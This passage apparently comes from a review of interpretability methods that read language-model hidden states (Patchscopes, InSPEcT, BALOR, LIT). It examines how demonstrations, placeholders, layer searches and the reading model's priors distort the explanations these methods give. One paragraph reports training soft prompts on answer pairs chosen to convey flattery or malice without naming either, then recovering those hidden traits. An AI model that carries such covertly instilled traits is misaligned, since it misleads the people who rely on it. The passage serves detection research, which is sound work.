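Models can give an ordinary word as a label even when the demonstrations omit it, so Liu's conclusion that they treat the demonstrated labels as an exhaustive list is too strong for such labels. In a version with four animals, leaving "dog" out of the demonstrations reduced its probability by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4, but the largest model still gave it about 41 per cent. Patchscopes outputs also go beyond their demonstrations. Pythia described the *Titanic* as "British passenger ship", although nothing in the target prompt is about ships.

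Another of Liu's experiments separates the effect of the demonstrations' format from that of their content. With the labels "very positive" and "very negative", the probability that the answer began with "very" rose from almost zero to between 0.74 and 0.98, whether the demonstrations were all positive, all negative or balanced. But the word after "very" depended on the demonstrations' content. The models gave "positive" a probability of 0.80 to 0.86 if all the demonstrations were positive, and 0.05 to 0.17 if all were negative. So an explanation can copy the format of its demonstrations without copying their content.

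The demonstrations may also hide something that a hidden state contains. Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B while the model processed prompts with eight misleading labels. In layers 9 to 11, the correct animal nearly always scored higher than the demonstrated one, but by layer 14 it never did. The later layers had replaced the correct answer. If the same happens after a patch, a fact's absence from an explanation is weak evidence that the state lacks it.

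These results come mostly from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Two instruction-tuned models showed the same effect on plain text, the format of the Patchscopes prompt. A chat format reduced the effect in one of them.

The order of demonstrations also matters, as *Beyond Prediction* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work. In one of Liu's experiments, a single correct demonstration raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent when it came last, just before the query, and had no effect when it came first. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that work against the most recent label. When they disabled those heads, the model favoured that label. In the entity prompt, the last description before "x" is of Samsung.

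### How much overlap a generic description earns

Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored entity descriptions with RougeL, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $c$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the common F1 version of the score is

$$F = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

Suppose the reading model ignored the vector and always wrote "American actor". The table shows the score it would get for each of four subjects. The reference descriptions are invented for illustration.

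| Reference description | Words in common | Score of "American actor" |
|---|---|---|
| American actor and filmmaker | 2 | 0.67 |
| American politician | 1 | 0.50 |
| American media personality and businesswoman | 1 | 0.29 |
| British passenger ship | 0 | 0.00 |

The third reference would fit Paris Hilton. Vicuna's correct description, "Socialite and television personality", scores only 0.22 against it, less than the generic description of somebody else scores. The correct description has four words and the reference has five, and RougeL can match "and" or "personality" but not both, because they appear in the opposite order in the reference.

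Many of the printed descriptions, including the one of Queen Victoria, are more specific than a generic phrase, so such phrases alone don't explain the published scores. But the scores include some overlap that a model could get from the prompt alone, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't subtract it. Comparing popular with unpopular subjects doesn't remove the problem, because a model that always wrote "American actor" would score higher on whichever group contained more American actors. The researchers found similar trends with measures of single-word overlap and similarity in meaning, but a generic description can also score well on those measures.

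### The token-repetition test

Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated five repetition prompts with different demonstrations and lengths, and tested them on LLaMA2 13B, an open model from Meta. They measured how often the output matched the token the model would have predicted from the original text, and how probable the output was under that prediction. The results were similar for all five prompts, particularly in the upper layers.

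A prompt with no demonstrations did worse overall than the repetition prompts. It consisted of meaningless padding tokens followed by a single token that received the patch, with just enough padding to keep the vector at its original position. Since the particular tokens made little difference but removing the demonstrations did, the repetition format itself seems to help the model read the vector. The comparison isn't perfect, because a long run of padding is also an unusual context.

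For next-token prediction, this is good evidence that the output doesn't depend on the content of the demonstrations, because a random token copied from the prompt would rarely be correct and copying would normally lower the score. When the output is a description, copying can raise the score, as copying "American actor" does. Five entity prompts with different subjects could therefore all score well because each supplied a different plausible phrase.

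The paper doesn't report such a test for the entity prompt. Replacing the prompt's three subjects with three chemical elements or three medieval battles would show whether the same states still produced the same descriptions. The stability of the repetition prompts doesn't show this, because their random tokens contain no descriptions to copy.

### When the explanation describes the placeholder

The repetition test also requires only one output token. A longer output risks placeholder contamination. For example, Vicuna 13B described "Paris Hilton" as a placeholder at layer 7, wrote "Variable representing any number of things or concepts" at layers 8 and 9, and wrote "x is a placeholder" at layer 10.

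These are reasonable explanations of the target prompt, where "x" is a placeholder, but they don't describe Paris Hilton. At layer 8, Vicuna also wrote the same sentence for "Dwayne Johnson" as for "Paris Hilton", so a reader couldn't tell from that sentence alone which name the vector came from.

Other outputs mix content from the target prompt and the patched vector. For "James Bond" at layer 10, Vicuna wrote "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series". The word "Variable" fits the prompt's placeholder, but the film series must come from the patched vector, since the prompt doesn't mention Bond. "Queen Victoria" still produced correct descriptions at layer 10, so the layer alone doesn't determine whether the prompt contaminates the output.

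The likely cause is attention to the original states of "x", which can occur in more layers when the patch is late. After a patch at layer 6, six layers of each new token's computation have access only to the original "x", not the patched vector. After a patch at layer 10, ten layers do. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present this as a possible explanation. In the entity experiment, the source layer always equalled the target layer, so a later patch changed both the vector and the exposure to "x". In their attribute-extraction experiment, which varied the two layers separately, accuracy was also lower for late target layers. This is consistent with contamination, but a late patch also leaves fewer layers to process the vector, which could lower accuracy too.

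One suggestion is to try other placeholders, or to patch several layers or tokens at once. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a different placeholder would be enough. It compared several placeholders in a related patching method that compresses prompts, and the choice made little difference as long as the token was neutral and the model always split it the same way. Accuracy depended more on where the patch was placed, and fell as the patch moved away from the placeholder. However, the experiment measured accuracy on simple tasks and didn't check whether longer outputs began to describe the placeholder.

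## Descriptions of soft prompts, tested with empty and nonsense target prompts

A description of Queen Victoria is easy to tell apart from demonstrations about Syria and Samsung, but this is harder when the demonstrations and the answer are the same kind of text. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) present InSPEcT, a variant of Patchscopes that always has this difficulty. Its target prompt lists classification tasks with their labels, and the intended output is another classification task with its labels. They also ran it without the demonstrations, which gives some idea of how much the demonstrations matter.

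### Vectors in place of an instruction

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that does the work of a written instruction. To make one, a researcher puts $n$ extra vectors in front of those for the input's tokens and adjusts only the extra ones by training, while the model's weights stay fixed. Ramati and colleagues train the vectors $p_1, \dots, p_n$ on labelled examples, each with a text $x$ and a label $y$, to minimise the average of

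$$-\log P(y \mid p_1, \dots, p_n,\ \text{Text: } x,\ \text{Label:})$$

After training on film reviews, the vectors make the model answer "positive" or "negative", although the input contains no instruction to do so.

Training rewards only correct labels, so a soft prompt's vectors don't have to resemble those of real words. One way to interpret them is to replace each vector with the nearest token. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, note that the resulting tokens often relate to the task but form a largely unreadable string. Sometimes the nearest tokens contradict the task. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, trained prompts for GPT-2 to be readable as well as effective, and found a trade-off between readability and effectiveness.

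A soft prompt may not always contain a message. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) analyses a soft prompt of 256 vectors for mathematics and concludes that it "does not learn a message that can be put into words". The vectors mainly made the model check its intermediate results, for example by raising the probability of "But" and "Check". The researchers could describe this effect in words, but they found it by comparing the model's outputs, not by reading the vectors.

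Unlike "Diana, Princess of Wales", a soft prompt also has no original text, so readers can compare its explanation only with the task that the vectors were trained on.

### Eight demonstrations and five tasks

InSPEcT runs the model on the soft prompt, saves the hidden states of all $n$ vectors at one layer, and patches them into $n$ placeholders at the end of the target prompt. The demonstrations come before the placeholders. In the target prompts that Ramati and colleagues print, there are three of them, taken from a pool of eight task descriptions that they wrote themselves:

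| Task in the pool | Labels |
|---|---|
| Emotion expressed in a text | joy, sadness, anger, fear |
| Whether the information in a sentence is correct | true, false |
| Genre of a passage from a book or film | science fiction, romance, thriller |
| Author of a text | Shakespeare, Marlowe |
| Season described in a text | summer, winter, autumn, spring |
| Type of customer feedback | bug report, feature request, compliment |
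| Type of email | spam, not spam |
| Political leaning of a text or author | left, right |

They trained soft prompts for five other tasks. SST-2 sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and SST-5 grades them in five steps from "terrible" to "great". AGNews sorts news articles into world, sports, business and technology. Subj separates objective from subjective sentences, and TREC sorts questions by the type of answer they need. TREC is missing from the main results because its soft prompts and their descriptions were both poor.

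For each task, they trained twelve soft prompts, three at each of four lengths (7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors), and saved copies during training. They interpreted each soft prompt with three target prompts that had different demonstrations. The models were LLaMA2-7B-Chat, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Two scores measure the descriptions. Class Rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description. ROUGE-1 measures single-word overlap with the closest of eight to ten reference descriptions, ignoring very common words such as "the". The best descriptions had a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9 and a Class Rate of 1.0. One soft prompt for SST-2, for example, gave "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Both scores rose with the soft prompt's accuracy on its task, and longer soft prompts gave better descriptions. For the Llama 3 models, scores dropped slightly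 at the highest accuracies, probably because of the soft prompts with only 7 vectors.

A description can score well on these measures without being accurate. Class Rate does not penalize wrong labels, so a description that lists every topic in a newspaper gets full marks on AGNews. To check ROUGE-1, four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions from 1 to 4. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the ROUGE-1 scores. But of the 36 descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, 18 got a rating of 2 and only 4 got the top rating.

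### Traces of the demonstrations

The five tasks share no labels with the pool, so a model that copied a demonstration word for word would have a Class Rate of zero. Its ROUGE-1 would also be low. For example, the demonstration "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear" has eight words after common words are removed. It shares only "identify" with the closest SST-2 reference that Ramati and colleagues print, which has six. Its ROUGE-1, in the usual F1 version, is then $2 \times 1 / (8 + 6) \approx 0.14$, so word-for-word copying can't explain scores of 0.8.

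Association is harder to rule out. The emotion task is close to sentiment classification, since joy is positive and sadness, anger and fear are negative. Sentiment is also one of the most common examples of text classification, so a model continuing a list of such tasks could easily produce "positive or negative" by itself. The true/false task is more loosely related to Subj, in that both sort sentences by their relation to fact. The task closest to AGNews in the pool is the one about genres, and "romance" does little to suggest "business". A correct description of AGNews is therefore better evidence about the hidden state than a correct description of SST-2.

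If each target prompt contains three of the eight descriptions, drawn at random, the emotion task appears in any one prompt with probability 3/8, and in at least one of three independent prompts with probability $1 - (5/8)^3$, or about 76 per cent. Comparing SST-2 scores from prompts with and without the emotion task would show how much it helps, but the published scores are averages over all three target prompts.

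Some of the printed descriptions do seem to mix the two sources. These four come from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct:

| Soft prompt trained for | Description | Similar task in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | "Identify the author of this text: terrible, good, neutral" | author of a text |
| SST-5 | "Is the information in this sentence good or bad?" | whether information is correct |
| AGNews | "classify this text into a genre: business, technology, entertainment" | genre of a passage |
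| Subj | "Objective: To identify the emotion expressed in the text" | emotion expressed in a text |

In the first three, the labels fit the soft prompt while the task fits the demonstration. The model seems to have kept the target prompt's task and changed the labels. If so, the labels in a description are better evidence about the hidden state than the words around them, and the demonstrations affect Class Rate less than ROUGE-1. The appendix doesn't record which target prompt produced which description, so the demonstrations may not have caused every mixture.

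In the fourth description, "objective" means an aim. The description is wrong about the task, but it contains one of the two labels, so its Class Rate is 0.5. LLaMA2-7B-Chat generated "the objective of this exercise is to assess the subjective value of the answer", which has a Class Rate of 1.0. Both appear in the appendix as examples of accurate descriptions.

The demonstrations may also affect what a description leaves out. Descriptions of SST-5 often list only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that these soft prompts may not cover the full range of sentiment. But with such soft prompts, the model still labelled 43.1 per cent of "terrible" reviews correctly and called another 50.1 per cent "bad", so it evidently could use the label "terrible". A simpler explanation is that no demonstration in the pool has more than four labels, and half have only two, so a list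 of three fits the pattern better than a list of five.

### The empty and nonsense prompts

Ramati and colleagues used two null prompts, target prompts with no relevant content, to test whether the demonstrations supply content or only a format. One was empty and the other was the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". They tested LLaMA2-7B-Chat with two soft prompts, one of 14 vectors for AGNews (95 per cent task accuracy) and one of 28 vectors for SST-2 (93 per cent). The table covers all nine outputs they print, and its last column counts the task's labels in each.

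| Soft prompt | Target prompt | Source and target layer | What the model wrote | Labels present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | empty | 6, 13 | a list of 13 topics, several of them repeated | 4 of 4 |
| AGNews | empty | 13, 8 | business, technology, entrepreneurship and a "World blanket" | 3 of 4 |
| SST-2 | empty | 15, 12 | a study of positive and negative experiences and mental health | 2 of 2 |
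| SST-2 | empty | 9, 12 | "positives and negatives", then the benefits of social media | 2 of 2, counting plurals |
| SST-2 | empty | 22, 8 | a summary of an enthusiastic film review | 1 of 2 |
| AGNews | Lorem ipsum | 3, 5 | 18 topics, mixed with fragments of computer code | 4 of 4 |
| AGNews | Lorem ipsum | 8, 6 | an apology, then a list of paired topics such as "Sports and leisure" | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Lorem ipsum | 7, 6 | critics' praise for a film set in a prison | 1 of 2 |
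| SST-2 | Lorem ipsum | 16, 5 | a fragment about "negative sentiment" | 1 of 2 |

The outputs are evidence that the hidden states carry information about the labels. Neither null prompt mentions news topics, sentiment or films, but the model wrote lists of topics for the AGNews soft prompt and evaluative language for the SST-2 soft prompt. When the target prompt is the same, that difference must come from the patched states. Two of the SST-2 outputs also mention films. The SST-2 soft prompt was trained on film reviews, but its labels don't refer to films, so the states may also carry some information about the kind of text.

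Ramati and colleagues also conclude that the demonstrations influence only the format of the descriptions, not their content. The control doesn't establish this. Labels can appear without demonstrations, but the demonstrations may still make them more frequent or help the model choose the right ones. For example, a model that wrote 13 topics with an empty prompt might write only the correct four after seeing demonstrations with short lists, which would improve the content as well as the format.

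The published scores all come from target prompts with demonstrations, and there is no control score to subtract from them. The null-prompt outputs varied too much in format for automatic scoring with ROUGE-1. But Class Rate only requires a search for the labels, so Ramati and colleagues could have computed it with an empty target prompt for every soft prompt and every saved copy. They don't report having done so, or say how often the null prompts produced nothing relevant. We therefore don't know how much the demonstrations contribute to the scores.

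Another way to measure it appears in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of soft prompts for models that read images. The study generates descriptions with and without the soft prompt and attributes only the difference in how well they work to the soft prompt. For InSPEcT, the equivalent would be an unpatched baseline that kept the demonstrations and left every "x" unchanged. The InSPEcT paper's null-prompt control, human ratings and results for the 70B model were added after the preprint that Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) released under the same title.

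### How the layers were chosen

The nine outputs come from nine different pairs of source and target layers. Ramati and colleagues give no rule for choosing a pair, either for the control or for the main experiments, but the choice has a large effect. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) ran InSPEcT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that most pairs produced complete nonsense. Neither the InSPEcT paper nor its code specifies which pairs to use, so they tried all 1,024 and kept the pair with the best score.

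A search like this can find a correct description by luck. If each pair had a 1 per cent chance of producing one whatever the hidden state contained, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts would be $1 - 0.99^{1024}$, or more than 99.99 per cent. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring layers give similar outputs, so real pairs aren't independent. The risk is greatest for an answer that the target prompt already makes likely, such as "positive or negative". It also affects the null-prompt outputs, because a few good examples are weaker evidence if they come from many attempts.

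After the search, Kongsomjit and colleagues mostly reproduced the original results. InSPEcT recovered all the labels for SST-2, Subj and AGNews and three of the five for SST-5, but only one of the six for TREC.

InSPEcT failed on new tasks. The researchers generated 5,500 classification tasks, each with five closely related labels, such as piano, violin, guitar, flute and drum. InSPEcT scored zero on both of their measures for the test tasks. For the musical instruments, its output repeated "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe" several times. That text is one of the demonstrations from the pool with a slightly different opening. The output was fluent and correctly formatted but contained nothing about music.

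The soft prompts probably did contain the label information. Kongsomjit and colleagues also trained a separate model to read the same kind of soft prompt, and it recovered 80 per cent of the labels. For the instruments, it named all five but also listed a harp, a cello and a banjo, which were not among them.

The failure could mean that InSPEcT depends on tasks that the model can partly guess, since sentiment and news topics are far more familiar than the made-up tasks. But the layers were also chosen differently in the two tests. For the original datasets, the search was fast enough to cover every pair of layers. For the new tasks, it would have taken about 95 days of computing, so Kongsomjit and colleagues used a subset to choose a single pair for all of them. A different pair might have worked for the instruments.

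Nobody appears to have published a replication of InSPEcT with shuffled or random demonstrations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* has the closest test, which rewords target prompts and adds suggested answers to them, but it uses relation prompts such as "The country of origin for x" rather than soft prompts.

### Why a rise during training is better evidence

A single good description can't be divided into what the state contributed and what the target prompt contributed. A series of descriptions from the same soft prompt can do more. Ramati and colleagues saved copies of each soft prompt after every 1,000 to 6,000 training examples and described them with demonstrations from the same pool. Let $s_T(h_t)$ be the average score with target prompt $T$ when the hidden states come from the copy saved at time $t$. The improvement since the start of training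 is

$$s_T(h_t) - s_T(h_0)$$

As in causal patching, whatever the target prompt and the reading model contribute to both terms cancels out, so the remaining difference must come from the change in the vectors. If the emotion task alone were enough to produce "positive or negative", an untrained soft prompt would score as well as a trained one.

Luck in the choice of layers doesn't explain a rise either, because a researcher who searches the same number of layer pairs for each copy has as many chances of a lucky hit before training as after.

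The scores might also rise because training moves the vectors to values that the model handles better. The vectors start out random, which may disrupt the model so much that it writes gibberish. After training, the model might follow the format of the demonstrations and fill it with a familiar task, which would raise the SST-2 scores even if the vectors contained nothing about sentiment. If so, an AGNews soft prompt would also become more likely to produce "positive or negative" during training. Scoring its descriptions against the SST-2 references would test this, but Ramati and colleagues report no such comparison. The printed examples count against this explanation, since the AGNews descriptions name news topics and the SST-2 descriptions name sentiments.

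The published curves also group the saved copies by accuracy rather than training time, and each point averages over copies from different random starts. The curves therefore show that more accurate soft prompts have better descriptions on average, but not that each prompt's description improves steadily during training.

Kongsomjit and colleagues question even this link. Their trained model often gave good descriptions of soft prompts with accuracy below 50 per cent. One soft prompt, for a task with the labels pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow, had an accuracy of 41 per cent and a perfect description. They suggest that the vectors may encode the right task while the model is too weak to carry it out. An accuracy of 41 per cent is still about twice chance for five labels, so the vectors clearly contained something relevant. The result comes from a different reading method, but it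 suggests that accuracy is only a rough measure of what a soft prompt contains, and that a poor description of a weak soft prompt may be a failure of InSPEcT.

### Trying the description as a prompt

Another test is to give the model the written description in place of the soft prompt. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) proposes a similar check, under the name plug-in evaluation, for words whose vectors are trained in much the same way. Ramati and colleagues tried it on three descriptions:

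| Task | Accuracy with the soft prompt | Accuracy with the description |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 95 per cent | 8.4 per cent |
| SST-2 | 90 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Subj | 96 per cent | 62 per cent |

The AGNews description was "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment". It contains all four labels, but the model did worse than chance with it because a bare list of topics doesn't tell a model to choose one, so a correct description can fail the test. Ramati and colleagues don't present their descriptions as replacements for soft prompts. They argue that no single description is fully faithful, partly because the model picks its words somewhat randomly, and they recommend looking for patterns across several target prompts.

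The test measures how useful a description is for the task, so it can't identify the description's source either. The text for SST-2 was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral". The model would reach 75 per cent with those words whether they came from the hidden state, the demonstrations or a person's guess. Averaging over several target prompts doesn't solve this, because if they all bias the model towards the same wrong answer, the average will be biased towards it too.

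### Asking without demonstrations

The strongest evidence in the paper comes from an experiment whose target prompt has no demonstrations. The experiment uses SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Some words in SNLI happen to correlate with particular answers, and a model can use them as shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues tested whether soft prompts trained on SNLI pick up these shortcuts and whether descriptions reveal them.

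They trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors each and saved copies over eight passes through the data. The target prompt requested a short sentence in reply to "What features are used for classifying each label in the following task", followed by the placeholders. They then counted three groups of words in the outputs:

- biased words, the five with the strongest misleading correlation for each label, taken from an earlier study;
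- the ten most frequent words in the outputs, apart from common words, digits and words in the target prompt;
- ten words picked at random from the outputs.

From each count, they subtracted the count for the same soft prompt before training. Biased words became more frequent early in training, while the other two groups became slightly less frequent. The subtraction removes words that the question would produce even with an untrained soft prompt, and the other two groups show that training didn't make every kind of word more frequent.

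This alone doesn't show that the model relies on the shortcuts. SNLI's sentences describe photographs, so a word such as "outside", one of the biased words, could appear because the soft prompt has picked up the subject matter. Ramati and colleagues therefore compared the descriptions with the model's predictions. For each biased word, they took the examples that contain it and computed

$$\text{bias} = \%\ \text{predicted as the correlated label} - \%\ \text{that truly have it}$$

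If 65 per cent of the examples with "outside" follow from the first sentence and the model predicts that 70 per cent do, the bias is 5 points. The bias was generally positive when the description contained biased words and centred on zero when it contained none (sign test for the difference, $p = 2.96 \times 10^{-11}$).

The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the data come from ten soft prompts, each saved several times and tested on several words, and copies of the same soft prompt are not independent. Training could also increase both the biased words and the biased predictions without the two being more closely connected. Comparing copies from the same stage of training would help rule that out. Even so, the result links the text to the model's behaviour on a separate set of inputs, which the scores for SST-2 and AGNews don't do.

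Hu and colleagues also avoid demonstrations. They put a soft prompt where a chat model's opening instructions normally go, and ask the model to repeat its instructions. In their main experiment, they told one model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the numbers alone. When asked to repeat its instructions, the model with the soft prompt often gave generic text such as "You are a helpful assistant". This failure is easier to notice than InSPEcT's, because the generic text clearly doesn't describe the soft prompt, while the familiar classification task that InSPEcT gives when it fails looks like a real answer.

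To avoid generic texts, they generated many candidates and kept those that made the training data most probable. The final text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. This search doesn't use the correct answer, unlike a search for the layers whose descriptions best match a reference. It does use the training data a second time, so some of the success may come from the search rather than the soft prompt. But seven search methods that didn't use a soft prompt's own description never named the animal, which suggests that the trained vectors were necessary.

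Hu and colleagues also trained soft prompts on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, selected to convey flattery or malice without mentioning either. The recovered texts often expressed the hidden trait, while those from randomly selected pairs were almost always generic. Some foreign content remained even without the demonstrations. One text recovered from the flattery data contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a remark about being judgmental about carbs. Neither the instruction used to select the data nor the request provided any basis for that remark.

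## What the reading model supplies from its own knowledge

A target prompt without demonstrations can still contribute to an answer, because the reading model may be able to complete it from memory. With "The capital of X is", the patched state only has to convey that X is France, and the model can supply "Paris". Researchers can search the target prompt for content that came from demonstrations, but they can't see content from the reading model's weights until the model outputs it. For familiar subjects, that content is usually correct.

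Detecting what the reading model adds from its own knowledge requires cases where that knowledge and the inspected state lead to different answers. Two papers construct such cases, one by describing familiar things in unusual ways and the other by training the inspected model on facts about people who don't exist.

### Purple broccoli

In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the hidden states of "broccoli" from the source prompt "Here is a purple broccoli" and patch them into "The color of x is green or purple?" A faithful explanation would be "purple", but the model often answers "green".

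Each item in their dataset has a noun and two possible answers, one of which the model is usually more likely to give. The source prompt always states the other. The items cover the colours of objects; the gender associated with a name, job, degree or character trait; the birthplace or religion associated with a name; and the age associated with a job. For the colour task, they took 1,146 nouns from an image dataset and found the two colour words that occurred most often with each noun in a large sample of web text.

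They then asked each model about the colour of every noun without patching anything, once with the common colour first and once with it second. A noun counted as biased if the model chose the common colour both times. This gave 166 biased nouns for Llama2-7b, 344 for Llama3.2-1b, 483 for Llama3-8b and 516 for Qwen3-4b. The remaining nouns formed the non-biased set. The score is the Show Rate, the share of items for which the model gives the answer stated in the source prompt:

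$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\left[M(T_i) = a_{i,\text{sec}}\right]$$

Here $M(T_i)$ is the patched model's answer to item $i$ and $a_{i,\text{sec}}$ is the less expected attribute. All four models had a lower Show Rate on biased nouns than on other nouns. The drop ranged from 11.84 to 28.47 per cent and averaged 18.84 per cent. Llama3-8b named the source prompt's colour for only 23.4 per cent of its biased nouns, and on the gender task it never gave the answer in the source prompt.

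Gong and colleagues conclude that the prior overrides information in the hidden state. However, the gap between the two sets partly follows from how they selected the nouns. Suppose the patched state conveyed "broccoli" and nothing about its colour. The model would choose the common colour for every biased noun, as it did when it read the noun as text, and its Show Rate would be zero. For a noun without a strong prior, it might choose whichever colour came first. That would give a Show Rate of 50 per cent, because the scores average over both orders of the colours. A large gap could therefore appear even if no state contained any colour.

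The study also gives little direct evidence that each state contained "purple". Gong and colleagues chose the patching layer partly by using the logit lens to see where states favoured the less expected attribute, but they don't report how many individual states did. If the state at "broccoli" contained little information from the word "purple", the answer "green" would reflect that missing information and not the reading model's failure to use it.

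Telling the model to ignore its prior wasn't reliable. On the gender task, an instruction beginning "Use only internal evidence from the input" raised Llama3-8b's Show Rate from 0 to 50 per cent but lowered Qwen3-4b's from 34.78 to 8.70 per cent. A model that always picks the first option would also score exactly 50 per cent, so the improvement may not mean that Llama3-8b read the state any better.

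### Subtracting the prior

Gong and colleagues propose a correction called BALOR, short for Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration. The model processes two prompts in parallel. The first, $T$, is the usual target prompt with the patched state. The second, $T^*$, is the same question with the noun written out and nothing patched in: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" Its answer reflects only the prior. BALOR combines the scores, or logits, that the two runs give to each possible next token $y$:

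$$p(y) = \text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\, l(y \mid T) - \alpha\, l(y \mid T^*)\right]$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The following scores are invented, with $\alpha = 1$:

| | Green | Purple | Purple minus green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun as text, $T^*$ | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Patched state, $T$ | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| BALOR | 3 | 4 | +1 |

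The patched run still favours "green", but by less than the prior does. BALOR amplifies that shift, and "purple" wins. If $g$ stands for the lead of "purple" over "green", the rule is

$$g_{\text{BALOR}} = g_T + \alpha\,(g_T - g_{T^*})$$

so a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to how the patch changed the lead and less to which colour the patched run preferred.

The correction worked well as measured by the Show Rate. The table gives the results, in per cent, for biased nouns in the colour task. In the open version, the prompt gives the unusual colours of other nouns as demonstrations and ends in "the color of x is", without naming the two colours.

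| Model | Two options, plain | Two options, BALOR | Open, plain | Open, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 37.05 | 49.39 | 5.42 | 52.10 |
| Llama3.2-1b | 39.10 | 71.66 | 14.24 | 69.77 |
| Llama3-8b | 23.40 | 56.42 | 10.97 | 47.62 |
| Qwen3-4b | 48.20 | 73.45 | 18.41 | 68.90 |

These results are for the more stable of BALOR's two versions, the one that adds each new token to both prompts. Gong and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 33 per cent, but that number matches Llama3-8b's rise from 23.40 to 56.42, which is 33 percentage points and more than doubles the score. The colour gains with two options match the peak gains in a test of many values of $\alpha$ on the same task, so the table probably shows results at the best $\alpha$ for each model.

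In every item, however, the correct answer is the less expected one. A rule that ignored the hidden state and always chose the less expected answer would have a Show Rate of 100 per cent. BALOR differs from that rule because it leaves the answer unchanged if the two runs give the same scores, but it can behave like the rule when a patch makes the noun harder to recognise. For example, if the patched state conveyed nothing, so that "green" and "purple" each scored 3, BALOR would give "green" 1 and "purple" 4. That is a larger lead than in the example where the state did favour "purple" somewhat.

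The paper does not control for this, since it tests BALOR only on biased items, where the source prompt states the less expected answer. An obvious control is "Here is a green broccoli", for which a faithful method should answer "green". If the patched state favoured "green" by 2 points and the written noun favoured it by 3, BALOR would answer correctly with $\alpha = 1$ but switch to "purple" with $\alpha = 3$. The paper tests values up to 4. A plain "Here is a broccoli" would also show how often the method produces "purple" when the source prompt does not mention it.

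The open version is better evidence that the states carry colour, because a model that suppresses "green" still has to choose among all the other colours. With BALOR, it named the right one for 48 to 70 per cent of nouns. But the correct colour is always the one that occurs with the noun second most often, so a model that rules out its most likely answer has a good chance of finding it. A source prompt with a colour that is rare for the noun would be a harder test. The open version doesn't solve the problem for gender and age, because they have only two possible answers.

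### What the source text already gives away

The broccoli test checks whether a patched state can override the reading model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, examines whether the reading model needs the state at all. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A description of the source text isn't privileged, since the researcher wrote that text.

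The tests covered Patchscopes and LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning), a method that fine-tunes the reading model to answer questions about hidden states. LIT also gives the reading model the states of every token at a layer, while a Patchscope gives it the state of only one token. The tests used six relations from the Patchscopes attribute-extraction experiment and two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. Each model read its own states. For comparison, each model also received the source text and the question as an ordinary prompt, without patching.

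For Llama 3.1, the text-only baseline and LIT both had an average accuracy of 0.64, and Patchscopes had 0.38. For Ministral, the averages were 0.68 for the text-only baseline, 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. The Patchscopes result is uncertain, because its average for Llama 3.1 rose to 0.49, still well below the baseline, when Li and colleagues ran the jobs one after another instead of in parallel. They attribute the difference to non-determinism, though the order of the jobs shouldn't matter if the model always picks its most probable token.

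A reading model doesn't have access to the source text, so the second experiment tests whether the hidden states hold enough of that text for LIT to answer from. Li and colleagues trained models on 8.8 million web passages to turn layer-15 states back into the words that produced them. With the states of all tokens, the reconstruction was almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences. With only the last token's state, it usually kept the structure but lost the details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

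They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3.1 that had no access to the states:

| Task | Source text | LIT | Text rebuilt from all states | Patchscopes | Text rebuilt from one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Country of a food | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
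| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Patchscopes has an advantage in this table because a correct answer at any target layer counts. With one source layer and one target layer, its average falls to about 0.10.

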